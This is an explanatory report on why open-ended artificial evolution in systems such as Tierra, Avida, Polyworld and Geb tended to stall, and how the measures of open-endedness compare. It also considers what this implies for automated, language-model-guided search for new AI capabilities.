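# Why open-ended artificial evolution stalled, and what that means for automated search for AI capabilities

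## Evolution inside a computer, open-endedness and capability search

Artificial evolution is Darwinian evolution run in software. A computer holds a population of programs, designs or strings of symbols, copies some of them with small errors, and lets the copies replace the rest. Engineers use the method to find designs they could not work out by hand. It is also important in artificial life, a field that studies life-like processes by building them. In this report, those processes are mostly self-copying programs in a simulated world. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) described genetic algorithms, a standard form of artificial evolution, as central to many of the field's models.

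Since the early 1990s, artificial life researchers have hoped that simulated worlds, once started, would keep producing novelty as living nature has, but most have stalled. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) reported that most such systems reach a nearly stable state rather quickly, after which nothing new in kind appears. A run on such a plateau still changes, but without new kinds of things or without further complexity. The stall long puzzled only a small field, but it now matters more widely because developers are again using evolutionary methods, often with language models writing the variations, to improve AI systems and find out what those systems can do.

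### One round of evolution

Evolution needs variation, inheritance and selection, and a toy problem can show all three. In Modeling Commons' *Simple Genetic Algorithm*, a teaching model, the goal is to find a string of bits that are all ones. Suppose the strings are eight bits long and the population has four members. The program scores each string by counting its ones, keeps the best two, and makes two copies of each. During copying, each bit has a one-in-eight chance of flipping, so a copy has one error on average, and about a third of copies have none.

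| Parent | Ones | Fate | Offspring | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11100101 | 5 | leaves two copies | 11110101 and 01100101 | 6 and 4 |
| 01101001 | 4 | leaves two copies | 01101011 and 01101001 | 5 and 4 |
| 01010001 | 3 | dies out | none | – |
| 00010010 | 2 | dies out | none | – |

After one round, the average number of ones has risen from 3.5 to 4.75, and the highest from five to six. The copying errors had no bias toward ones. In a string with five ones, a random flip does harm five times out of eight, so without selection the population would drift back toward half ones and half zeros. Selection raises the number of ones, and inheritance lets each round build on the last. Progress gets harder as the strings improve, because in a string with seven ones only one flip in eight helps. Once 11111111 appears, no further improvement is possible, and selection only removes the worse strings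 that errors keep producing.

Real applications replace the bit string with something more useful, such as a computer program or the layout of a robot's body. The general procedure, called evolutionary search, is to maintain a population of candidates, vary them, and use a selection rule to decide which to keep. In the toy problem, the rule uses a fitness function, a score written by the designer that decides which candidates reproduce. The program or test that computes the score is the evaluator. Here it is a line of code that counts ones. For a robot, it might be a physics simulator that measures how far the robot walks, and the results then depend heavily on whether the simulator is accurate.

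### Selection by score and selection by survival

Nature has no fitness function that scores organisms. Some artificial worlds, most famously Tierra and Avida, imitate this by making programs compete for a limited resource such as memory or processor time. Programs that copy themselves faster or survive longer leave more descendants. The designer writes the rules of the world but does not rank the programs. Taylor calls this intrinsic natural selection, and contrasts it with the extrinsic selection that a fitness function imposes.

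The bit-string problem also has a fixed target. In a world where programs compete, each program's environment includes other evolving programs, so a trick that works in one generation may fail in the next. Taylor lists this changing environment among the things that can keep evolution going. Without a score, however, the designer loses the most direct way to steer the result.

Many systems fall somewhere between counting ones and pure survival. *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes a platform with no overall score, in which longer genomes use more energy and hard resource limits remove some agents. But survivors must also compare well with rivals on energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interaction, and when novelty runs low, the program brings back older genotypes from an archive of earlier candidates. Sharma chose those measures and wrote the novelty rule, so selection does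 not depend on survival alone.

### What "open-ended" means

Taylor informally defines open-ended evolution as evolution in which "new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear". The main lesson he draws from sixty years of digital organisms is that variation, inheritance and selection are not enough to produce it. The bit strings are a trivial example. They have all three, but there are only 256 strings of eight bits, so new ones must eventually stop appearing.

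"New" and "surprising" are hard to measure, and they don't specify who is surprised. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) tried to define them exactly for any system, evolutionary or not. In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be organisms, designs, scientific papers or game strategies. An observer builds a statistical model from the artifacts seen so far and uses it to predict later ones. L(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to an earlier time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

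Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning today, then for any artifact there will be a later one that it predicts worse. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the history always predicts any given future artifact better. Hughes and colleagues admit that "always" is strict, and offer a looser version in which the error may rise with a longer history, but only with small probability.

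Two television examples show what each condition rules out. In the first, the screen shows pure static, with every pixel taking one of 256 grey levels at random. An observer eventually learns that all the levels are equally likely. From then on its error stays at eight bits per pixel, so no later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one, and the static fails the novelty condition. In the second, someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the old channels carry no information about the next one, so the system fails the learnability condition. A definition that required only novelty would count this second system as open-ended.

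Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, even in a game with fixed rules. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go largely by playing against themselves, and the artifacts here are the successive strategies they produced in training. Human experts found the moves surprising and could improve by studying them, so Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for experts. An observer that already knew perfect play, and judged each strategy by how it would fare against perfect play, would find nothing novel. For an average player, the strategies eventually become too strange to learn from.

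The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a while. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept showing new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits in the range of tasks and the size of the agent's network, and call AdA finitely open-ended. By this standard, many of the stalled artificial worlds may also have been open-ended, over short time horizons. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about safety on the definition's two conditions.

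### Novelty, complexity and ability

A system can go on producing new things without producing more complex ones. If we lengthen the bit strings to 200 bits and drop the score, the population can wander among some 10⁶⁰ strings practically without repeating itself, but the strings need not become more complex. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a real model of this sort, by Arend Hintze, which produces new entities without end. The paper calls their diversity trivial because the entities are statistically very similar. It also reprints an earlier classification, from a workshop in York, that lists the ongoing generation of adaptive novelty and the ongoing growth of complexity as separate kinds of open-ended evolution.

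Sharma ran Genesis twelve times for 10,000 generations each and called a run active if at least a tenth of the changes to the genomes typically lasted more than 500 generations. Seven runs were active, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere between about 30 and 82 percent. Sharma also estimated the complexity of the evolved forms by measuring how far a computer could compress a description of them, a common method because repetitive things compress well. This measure levelled off in the same narrow band in all seven active runs, so evolution was continuing without producing more complex forms.

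So whether a run has stalled can depend on the definition used. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions including one from 1999 that requires only that new forms keep appearing, and one from 2008 that requires that complexity be able to increase indefinitely. Hintze's model might meet the first but not the second. Taylor's wording, which includes "sometimes more complex", falls between the two.

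A system can produce novelty or complexity without getting better at anything, and that difference is what matters to anyone worried about AI capabilities. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to Hughes and colleagues that an agent may produce novel and learnable strategies forever without acquiring anything that improves its performance. They propose counting only useful information, meaning the least an agent must know about its environment to reach a given level of reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising that amount at a steady rate. A row of ten slot machines with unknown payouts is not open-ended, because the agent needs at most 3.3 bits of information to know which machine to play, and nothing else it learns will help. One environment that qualifies offers an endless list of options, most of them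 bad, which the agent can combine freely, so there is always another good one worth finding. Their proofs cover only simple choice problems of this kind, but the objection holds more generally, so an evolutionary run that keeps producing new things is not necessarily a step toward a more capable system.

### Training, language models and the search for capabilities

Most modern AI comes from training neural networks, not from evolution. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights when the network makes mistakes. The usual method is gradient training. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower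 the error. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process.

With the bit strings, each candidate yields only a single score, so the program has to find improvements by trial and error. A gradient gives a direction for every weight at once, but the error has to vary smoothly with the weights. Evolutionary search doesn't require this smoothness and works on anything that an evaluator can score, including the text of a computer program.

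A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text, typically to predict what comes next, and then refine, for instance by rewarding good answers. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed body of data is not open-ended, because an observer able to model that data would eventually stop being surprised. But they see a use for such models inside an evolutionary loop. Randomly flipping a bit in a computer program usually breaks it. In language-model-guided evolution, a language model makes the changes instead, because it can read the program and write a variant that makes sense.

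Automated capability search is any automated process that looks for new abilities in AI systems by changing or probing them. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define a capability as a task or function that a system can perform, and how competently it does so under given conditions. Searches that change the system include ADAS, which evolves new designs for AI agents built on language models. Probing searches look for abilities that a system already has but nobody has noticed.

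*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a search of the probing kind. One language model, the "scientist", is given a random sample of tasks from an archive and invents a new one, with code or instructions for marking the answers. It discards the task if it is too similar to its nearest neighbours in the archive. Otherwise a second model, the subject, attempts the task, and the result goes into the archive. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. About a fifth of new proposals were still passing at the end, so by this count the search had not plateaued. The count should be treated with some caution, because the same model proposed the tasks and judged their novelty, and a new task need not be a harder one. Human raters found 92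 percent of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic marking, but less so on very difficult tasks, where a search for alarming abilities would most need reliable marks.

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks unaided. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a survey of how large companies respond to AI risks, includes deception, weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation among these capabilities. The harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. Developers also classify these capabilities by severity. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready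 precedent.

Whether evolutionary search is a plausible way to reach such abilities depends on why the artificial worlds stalled and whether the same cause still limits today's searches. If the worlds were too poor or the runs too short, richer environments and more computing power may already have eased the problem. If the problem was random mutation, language models may have solved it. But if selection for a fixed goal blocks invention, most of today's searches have the same weakness, because they rank candidates by a score. Some researchers hold that certain worlds never stalled, in which case the earlier results offer little reassurance about the new searches.

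## What happened in Tierra, Avida and later artificial worlds

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist then at the University of Delaware, built Tierra because he hoped to start a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid spread of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray explains that he skipped the origin of life. He wrote one self-copying program by hand and left the rest to mutation and competition.

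Tierra's programs run on a virtual computer, a machine that exists only as software. Ray used one because he worried that programs evolving in a real computer's machine code might turn into viruses that were hard to eradicate. Since random changes usually break ordinary code, he also designed a more forgiving language of just 32 instructions, each five bits long. Programs in this language locate code by matching patterns instead of using numerical addresses. A jump instruction comes with a short pattern of ones and zeros, and the machine moves to the nearest complementary pattern in memory.

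A run starts with a single copy of the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and can only copy itself. It locates its own beginning and end, subtracts to get its length, reserves that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as a separate program. The machine gives every program a slice of processor time in turn. It also flips bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The memory has room for 60,000 instructions. Once it is 80 percent full, with about 375 programs, a routine called the reaper starts deleting whichever program is at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that make errors move up faster, so the reaper tends to delete old and faulty programs first.

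In Tierra, programs can read and run each other's code but cannot overwrite it, and this made parasites possible. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation turns 1100 into 1110, the program's search for its end stops at the copying routine, and it measures itself as 45 instructions long. Its offspring get only those 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine, so they cannot reproduce alone. But when one of them calls for a copying routine, the machine searches nearby memory, and if an intact program lies within a few hundred instructions, that program's routine copies the parasite. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. When they became too common, hosts grew scarce and the parasites died off. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again.

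Some programs of 79 instructions then resisted the 45-instruction parasite, but a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine reset the parasite's processor so that it copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. In that population, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside others of their kind, because each needed its neighbour to pass control back to it. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions settled between the neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

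Ray had programmed none of these relationships, but Taylor argued in *Creativity in Evolution* that they appeared because the design of Tierra and its ancestor program made them very easy to find. The first parasite supports his point, since a single flipped bit produced it.

In his longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions, Ray allocated processor time in proportion to program length, so long programs suffered no penalty. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. After that, long quiet periods alternated with short chaotic ones, but Ray did not see the populations move to a substantially different range of program sizes. Two populations died out, probably because their programs had become too long to copy without errors.

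So the programs kept changing, but new kinds of innovation stopped appearing. Taylor sorts Tierra's innovations into ecological solutions, such as parasitism, and optimisations, which make the code more efficient. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that programs became up to 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours. They also evolved loop unrolling, a known programming technique that repeats the body of a loop to reduce bookkeeping. But Taylor was looking for larger steps, such as a new sense or single cells joining into a body, and he thought systems like Tierra could produce only more ecological solutions and optimisations.

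### Longer programs without more complexity

The growth from 80 instructions to several hundred might look like progress, but much of a long program can be junk. About a decade after Ray's paper, Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, set out to measure how much of each program mattered. For a program x, his measure of complexity is

C(x) = L log₂ N − log₂ ω(L, x)

Here L is a length at least as great as the program's own, and N is the number of possible instructions. Tierra has 32, so each is worth five bits and the first term is simply the length in bits. The symbol ω stands for the number of different programs of that length that behave as x does. (Strictly, C is the value that the formula approaches as L grows.)

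Suppose a program has 80 instructions, and 20 of them could be replaced by any others without changing what it does. At 5 bits per instruction, the genome is 400 bits long. The 20 idle places can be filled in 32²⁰ ways, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 100 bits. Subtracting this from the genome's length gives a complexity of 300 bits, or 60 instructions. If the program gains another 100 idle instructions, the length and the logarithm both grow by 500 bits, so the complexity stays at 300. A string of gibberish has a complexity of zero, because almost every other string is equivalent to it.

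To apply the formula, Standish had to decide when two programs behave alike. A Tierran program's behaviour depends on its neighbours, so he pitted the programs saved from a long run against each other in pairs. He counted programs with the same results against every opponent as one type, which left 26 types. He could not count every program equivalent to each type, so he estimated the number by exploring variants, usually up to two mutations away. Even this took nearly eight years of processor time, which he fitted into about three months by running many processors at once.

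The run executed six billion instructions, again with no penalty on length. Programs grew in length from 80 to 526 instructions within the first 1.4 billion executed, but their complexity showed no sign of increasing. The table lists some of the types, with their complexity measured in instructions.

| Appeared after (millions of instructions executed) | Length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ancestor) | 80 | 70.0 |
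| 2 | 45 | 36.8 |
| 359 | 236 | 63.8 |
| 2,461 | 194 | 42.8 |
| 3,321 | 397 | 34.3 |
| 5,104 | 38 | 26.2 |

The ancestor, which Ray had written by hand, was the most complex of the 26 types. The 397-instruction program was five times as long as the ancestor but half as complex.

This was a single run, and Standish concedes that complexity might need much longer to build up in the junk. His result also depends on defining behaviour by contests between pairs. His follow-up, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, varied the penalty on length in small steps and ran each setting for up to ten billion instructions. With a slight penalty, one run produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor, so Tierra is capable of some growth in complexity. But that program appeared within the first 50 million instructions. One more program exceeded the ancestor's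 complexity, at 4.1 billion instructions, and only simple ones arose after it. Standish suspected that it might be better to measure the complexity of the whole ecosystem, but he had no good theory of how to do it.

### Avida

In Tierra a program could do better only by copying itself more efficiently or by exploiting its neighbours. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) introduced a similar world, laid out on a grid, in which programs could also learn to do arithmetic. The best-known Avida experiment, reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), tested whether mutation and selection could build a function too complicated to arise in one step.

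They rewarded programs with extra energy, and therefore speed, for performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The language supplies only one logical operation, NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Programs have to build the other functions from it. The two easiest functions each double a program's speed, and harder ones multiply it by 4, 8 or 16. The hardest is EQU, which returns a 1 wherever two strings agree. It needs at least five NAND operations and multiplies speed by 32. The rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all nine functions gets energy 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fast as a program of the same length that performs none.

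Each run began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the functions. Runs lasted about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 runs.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor, in a program of 60 instructions. It depended on 35 of them, 22 of which also served simpler functions. The mutation just before it destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. The other runs that evolved EQU did so through different sequences of mutations. In each of the 23 runs that evolved it, the parent of the first program to perform EQU could already perform at least four of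 the eight simpler functions, but no single one was required.

The researchers then changed what they rewarded.

| Functions rewarded | Runs | Runs in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

In Avida, removing the rewards for one or two simpler functions made little difference, because the complex function evolved by other routes. With none of those rewards, it never evolved, although those populations tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Without rewards for the intermediate steps, selection did not favor them.

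This is strong evidence that mutation and selection can build a complex function step by step, but it doesn't show open-endedness, because Lenski and colleagues chose EQU and the rewards leading up to it before the runs began. Once programs in the traced lineage performed all nine functions, there were no more rewards to gain, and they could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently. This is much like the bit strings reaching 11111111, because Avida's rewards act much like a fitness function even though Avida does not rank its programs. Standish notes that complexity grew in Avida after researchers had made the environment more complex by adding tasks.

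### Polyworld

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld simulates creatures that see their surroundings as coloured pixels. A small neural network controls each creature's actions, including moving, eating, mating and attacking. Genes determine the network's layout and how fast it learns. The creatures get energy from food or from eating each other, and two of them reproduce if they are in the same place and both try to mate.

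Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, asked whether selection was making the brains more complex or they were merely drifting that way. Their measure of complexity is high when parts of a network are specialised but also work together. For comparison, they repeated each run with selection switched off. Births and deaths happened at the same moments as in the original, but the computer chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. They made ten pairs of runs, with each run lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

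For roughly the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. This makes sense because the starting creatures could not sustain their numbers and had to improve or die out. Then complexity levelled off, and by about step 7,000 the randomly drifting populations had overtaken the selected ones. On average, they stayed ahead to the end. Yaeger and colleagues think evolution had found a "good enough" solution. Most changes to it were harmful, so selection now held complexity in place.

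The genes could encode more complex brains than the ordinary runs produced. When the researchers made complexity itself the fitness function, it rose to about three times its level in those runs. But the resulting creatures mostly spun around, which would have been of little use in the ordinary world.

Seven of the ten ordinary runs stayed on the plateau. The other three became more complex again after step 20,000, apparently because a better behaviour had spread. If Yaeger and colleagues had stopped the runs at that point, all ten would have seemed to have stopped evolving. A plateau in a run as short as 400 generations is therefore weak evidence that evolution has ended.

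### A comparison with living bacteria

Lenski also directs a much longer experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*, and he describes the experiment's design in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* Since 1988, twelve populations have lived in flasks with a small supply of glucose. Every day the researchers move 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.7 generations. They freeze samples along the way so they can later thaw old bacteria and have them compete with new ones.

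*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested nine of the twelve populations and found that fitness had risen in all nine between generations 40,000 and 60,000, by 5.1 percent on average, even though the environment had stayed the same. It compared this gain with the predictions of two curves fitted to earlier data. A curve with a ceiling, at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness, predicted only 1.3 percent. The other curve was a power law, in which fitness after t generations is (0.00515t + 1)^0.095. It rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling, and it predicted 3.9 percent, which was closer but still too low.

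The experiment had reached 73,500 generations when the pandemic interrupted it, according to *The stagnation paradox*. Fitness here means success in competition, and the paper points out that the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. The size of a fitness gain can also depend on how fitness is defined. Fink and Manhart (2026) show in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* that different ways of calculating fitness can even change which of two mutants ranks higher.

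The bacteria have kept improving for far longer than the Avida or Polyworld runs lasted. But most of this improvement could be what Taylor calls "more of the same", since a population can keep getting fitter without producing anything new in kind. One population did produce something new when it evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the flasks that the others cannot use. Only one of the twelve populations did this, which suggests that such novelties can be rare even in living things, at least in an environment this simple.

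### What researchers agree on

Artificial worlds usually produce a burst of early novelty and then plateau. Researchers widely agree on this pattern, though not on its cause, but some argue from statistics of evolutionary activity that a few worlds, notably one called Geb, never stalled. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, by Standish, notes that Tierra produces most of its diversity at the very start of a run. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) describes evolution as petering out after the parasites, hyper-parasites and cheats, and Standish concluded the same about both Tierra and Avida. As of 2015, according to Taylor, no artificial world had remained so interesting that its researcher was "unwilling to press the 'off' switch". *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) still treats continuing open-ended evolution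 as difficult to produce.

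## The view that some systems never stalled and the verdict depends on the measure

Taylor's test of an artificial world was whether its researcher would willingly switch it off. The answer depends on the researcher's patience and on how much of the world a person can take in by watching. Because evolution could continue unnoticed, some researchers prefer quantitative measures. By the best-known of these, at least one artificial world, Alastair Channon's Geb, had not stalled when its runs ended.

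### Counting what persists

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, start from the idea that a useful innovation tends to persist. They attach a counter to each inherited component of a system, which may be a gene, a whole genotype or, for fossils, a family of species. In the simplest version, the counter goes up by one for each time step the component exists. It drops to zero if the component dies out. They call the count the component's activity, written aᵢ(t) for component i at time t.

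Four statistics follow from the counters:

- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present.
- Total activity is the sum of their counters, Σ aᵢ(t).
- Mean activity is total activity divided by diversity.
- New activity takes only the components whose counters have just reached a level that suggests they are useful, adds up those counters, and divides by diversity.

Suppose a world runs for five steps and has three components. A lasts throughout, B dies out after step 2, and C appears at step 3. Suppose also that a count of exactly 3 marks a component as newly useful.

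| Step | A | B | C | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |

A registers as a new adaptation at step 3 and C at step 5. B never does, because it died too young.

A component can also last by luck, so Bedau and colleagues run a neutral shadow beside the real system. Like the control runs in Polyworld, the shadow copies the timing of births and deaths but selects at random. The researchers set the threshold for new activity at the count equally likely to come from either run, then subtract the shadow's activity from the real run's. If the toy world's shadow had a mean activity of 2.5 at step 5, only 1.5 of the real run's 4 would be evidence of selection.

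Adding a shadow can change the result considerably. Studies of Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem, had used an arbitrary threshold of 10 individuals. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* added a shadow and found a threshold of 50. Between 10 and 50, the real and random runs looked nearly the same.

### The classes, and where the fossils fell

Bedau and colleagues sort systems by the long-term trend in each statistic. A statistic is unbounded if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. It is positive if its average over time does not fall to zero. They found three classes: no adaptive activity, bounded activity and unbounded activity. The last row of the table is a variant they noted as possible but had never observed.

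| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | bounded | zero | zero | every neutral shadow |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo, at moderate mutation rates |
| Unbounded, through diversity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |
| Unbounded, through persistence | bounded | positive | unbounded | Geb |

Echo is John Holland's simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate. It did no better than its shadow with almost no mutation or with mutation at nearly every position. When mutation rates were moderate and interactions were frequent, new adaptations kept appearing, but diversity always levelled off.

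To measure evolution in the biosphere, Bedau and colleagues used two fossil collections, one of 7,111 families of all kinds and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Since the Cambrian period, diversity had grown, new families had kept arriving, and mean activity had stayed level, which put the biosphere in the unbounded class. The researchers could not run a shadow of the Earth for comparison, but they argued that they did not need one because a family that left any fossils must already have been fairly successful. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, a bias that can make diversity seem to grow.

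They suspected that no artificial system belonged in the unbounded class, and thought building one should be among the field's highest priorities.

### Geb

Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), reported that evolution in Geb was unbounded. Geb is a grid of 400 squares, each with room for one agent. A small neural network controls each agent and takes its inputs from the networks of agents nearby. Agents can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of them or mate with it. Geb has no fitness function, and an agent's success depends entirely on how it interacts with other agents.

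In every run, the first species to dominate turned in tight circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Its members kept each other active by exchanging signals. Later, "rebels" evolved whose networks picked up those signals. The rebels turned to face the circling agents and attacked them.

Channon's components were, roughly, the genes that took part in building some agent's network. Every 1,000 steps, he recorded which ones were present. A typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. In seventeen of his twenty runs, total and mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow, and new adaptive genes kept appearing.

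Channon found two faults in the test after his system passed it. First, after millions of random births, the shadow population has so little in common with the real one that it no longer shows what luck alone would do to the real one. Second, the mean is too easy to raise. If component A in the toy world survived forever, it could keep raising the mean even if nothing else lasted. Channon preferred the median, but with the original shadow the median rose in both populations, and he could draw no firm conclusion from the difference.

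So Channon built a stricter shadow. After each snapshot, the program resets the shadow to a copy of the real population and lets it run with random selection until the next one. A gene gains a point if it survives only in the real run and loses a point if it survives only in the shadow. A useless gene should gain and lose points equally often, so its score wanders around zero. The lowest score in any run was above −30, so he took +30 as the threshold for a useful gene. In fifteen of twenty new runs, median activity kept rising and useful new genes kept appearing. The other five failed because the population nearly died out or its only species stopped reproducing, which he attributed to the world's small size.

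In a later paper, *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon describes how two other researchers, Stout and Spector, tried to break both versions of the test by building deliberately unlifelike systems that would be classed as unbounded. They failed. The case for Geb is strong because it met a standard that other people had set and then a harder one, which no other system had met as of 2019.

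### Passing while looking dull

Others had doubted the original standard before Channon tightened it. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley tried to pass it with the simplest possible models. In one, each square of a grid holds a fixed "host", a 32-bit string. "Parasites", also 32-bit strings, spread from square to square and can displace a neighbouring parasite if they match its host at least as well as it does. Diversity and mean activity grew throughout the runs, and new activity stayed positive. Yet Maley thought nobody would be satisfied with the model as an example of open-ended evolution, because its products would never surprise anyone.

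Channon rejects the result because the model had less new activity than its shadow, and because Maley stopped the runs when the grid was half full and everything was still expanding. Maley's reason for stopping there was that life on Earth is probably still expanding too, since most of the sunlight that reaches the planet goes unused. But Maley concedes that by this standard, many artificial worlds would probably count as unbounded if researchers looked only at their growth phase. Channon is right that the toy model did not properly pass, but Maley's broader complaint, that the statistics don't measure whether the products are interesting, also applies to Geb.

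Geb's novel behaviours become impossible in practice to understand or even identify, which Channon himself calls a significant weakness. He could say only that species after the rebels resembled earlier ones but were different. The evidence that Geb kept producing new behaviours is therefore almost entirely statistical.

Persistence is also an imperfect sign of invention. Selection can preserve a good component unchanged for a very long time while its counter keeps rising. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) points out that using the median does not fully solve this. If selection holds just over half of the components in place, the median can rise forever while the rest behave like an ordinary bounded system. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of a simulated world of flowing matter, instead counts a component's activity only while its share of the population is growing.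 Counting age can also miss adaptation. In one of Maley's models, hosts and parasites evolved against each other, and each successful adaptation soon provoked a response that made it useless. Selection was strong, but few components lasted long enough for their age to reflect it.

### Finite runs and chosen components

"Unbounded" describes what would happen if a run went on forever. Channon accepts that no finite run can establish that growth is unbounded, and suggests stating how long it continued. Diversity cannot grow forever, since computers have limited memory and the Earth has a limited number of atoms. According to Dolson and colleagues, earlier users of the statistics seem to have judged boundedness by whether a line on a graph looked as if it was flattening. They recommend fitting curves with and without a ceiling, as Lenski's group did for its bacteria. This is better than judging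 by eye, but it is still extrapolation. A plateau does not prove that growth has ended either, since the three Polyworld runs started climbing again after levelling off.

The experimenter also has to decide what to count, and that choice affects the numbers. Channon first counted whole genes, but harmless mutations kept turning one gene into another and resetting its counter, so he sensibly switched to counting the parts of genes that mattered most.

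A harder problem arises if evolution produces a kind of thing that nobody planned to count. At the York workshop, reported in Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), David Ackley argued that counting components chosen in advance would miss major transitions, in which separate individuals combine into a new kind of individual, as cells did in animal bodies. Bedau and colleagues had foreseen this problem and had a partial answer. They expected a big innovation to have measurable effects at other levels, so that a count of cell types, for instance, would jump when many-celled life began. They saw no such jump in Echo. Packard and colleagues describe another method, from a study of patents, in which a learning algorithm identifies new clusters of technology as they form and the researchers count the clusters.

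### Four hallmarks instead of one verdict

Dolson and colleagues think that sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended has been largely unproductive. Their MODES toolbox measures four hallmarks of open-endedness separately. Instead of a shadow, it normally uses a persistence filter, which ignores any component that has no descendants a set number of generations later.

- Change is the number of surviving components that were not there at the previous check.
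- Novelty is the number that have never passed the filter before. A population that alternates between two old forms shows change but no novelty.
- Complexity is the largest number of meaningful positions in any one genome. A position is meaningful if disabling it lowers fitness.
- Ecology measures how many types coexist and how evenly, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each type's share. Four equally common types score 2 bits. If one type makes up 97 percent and three others 1 percent each, the score is only about 0.24.

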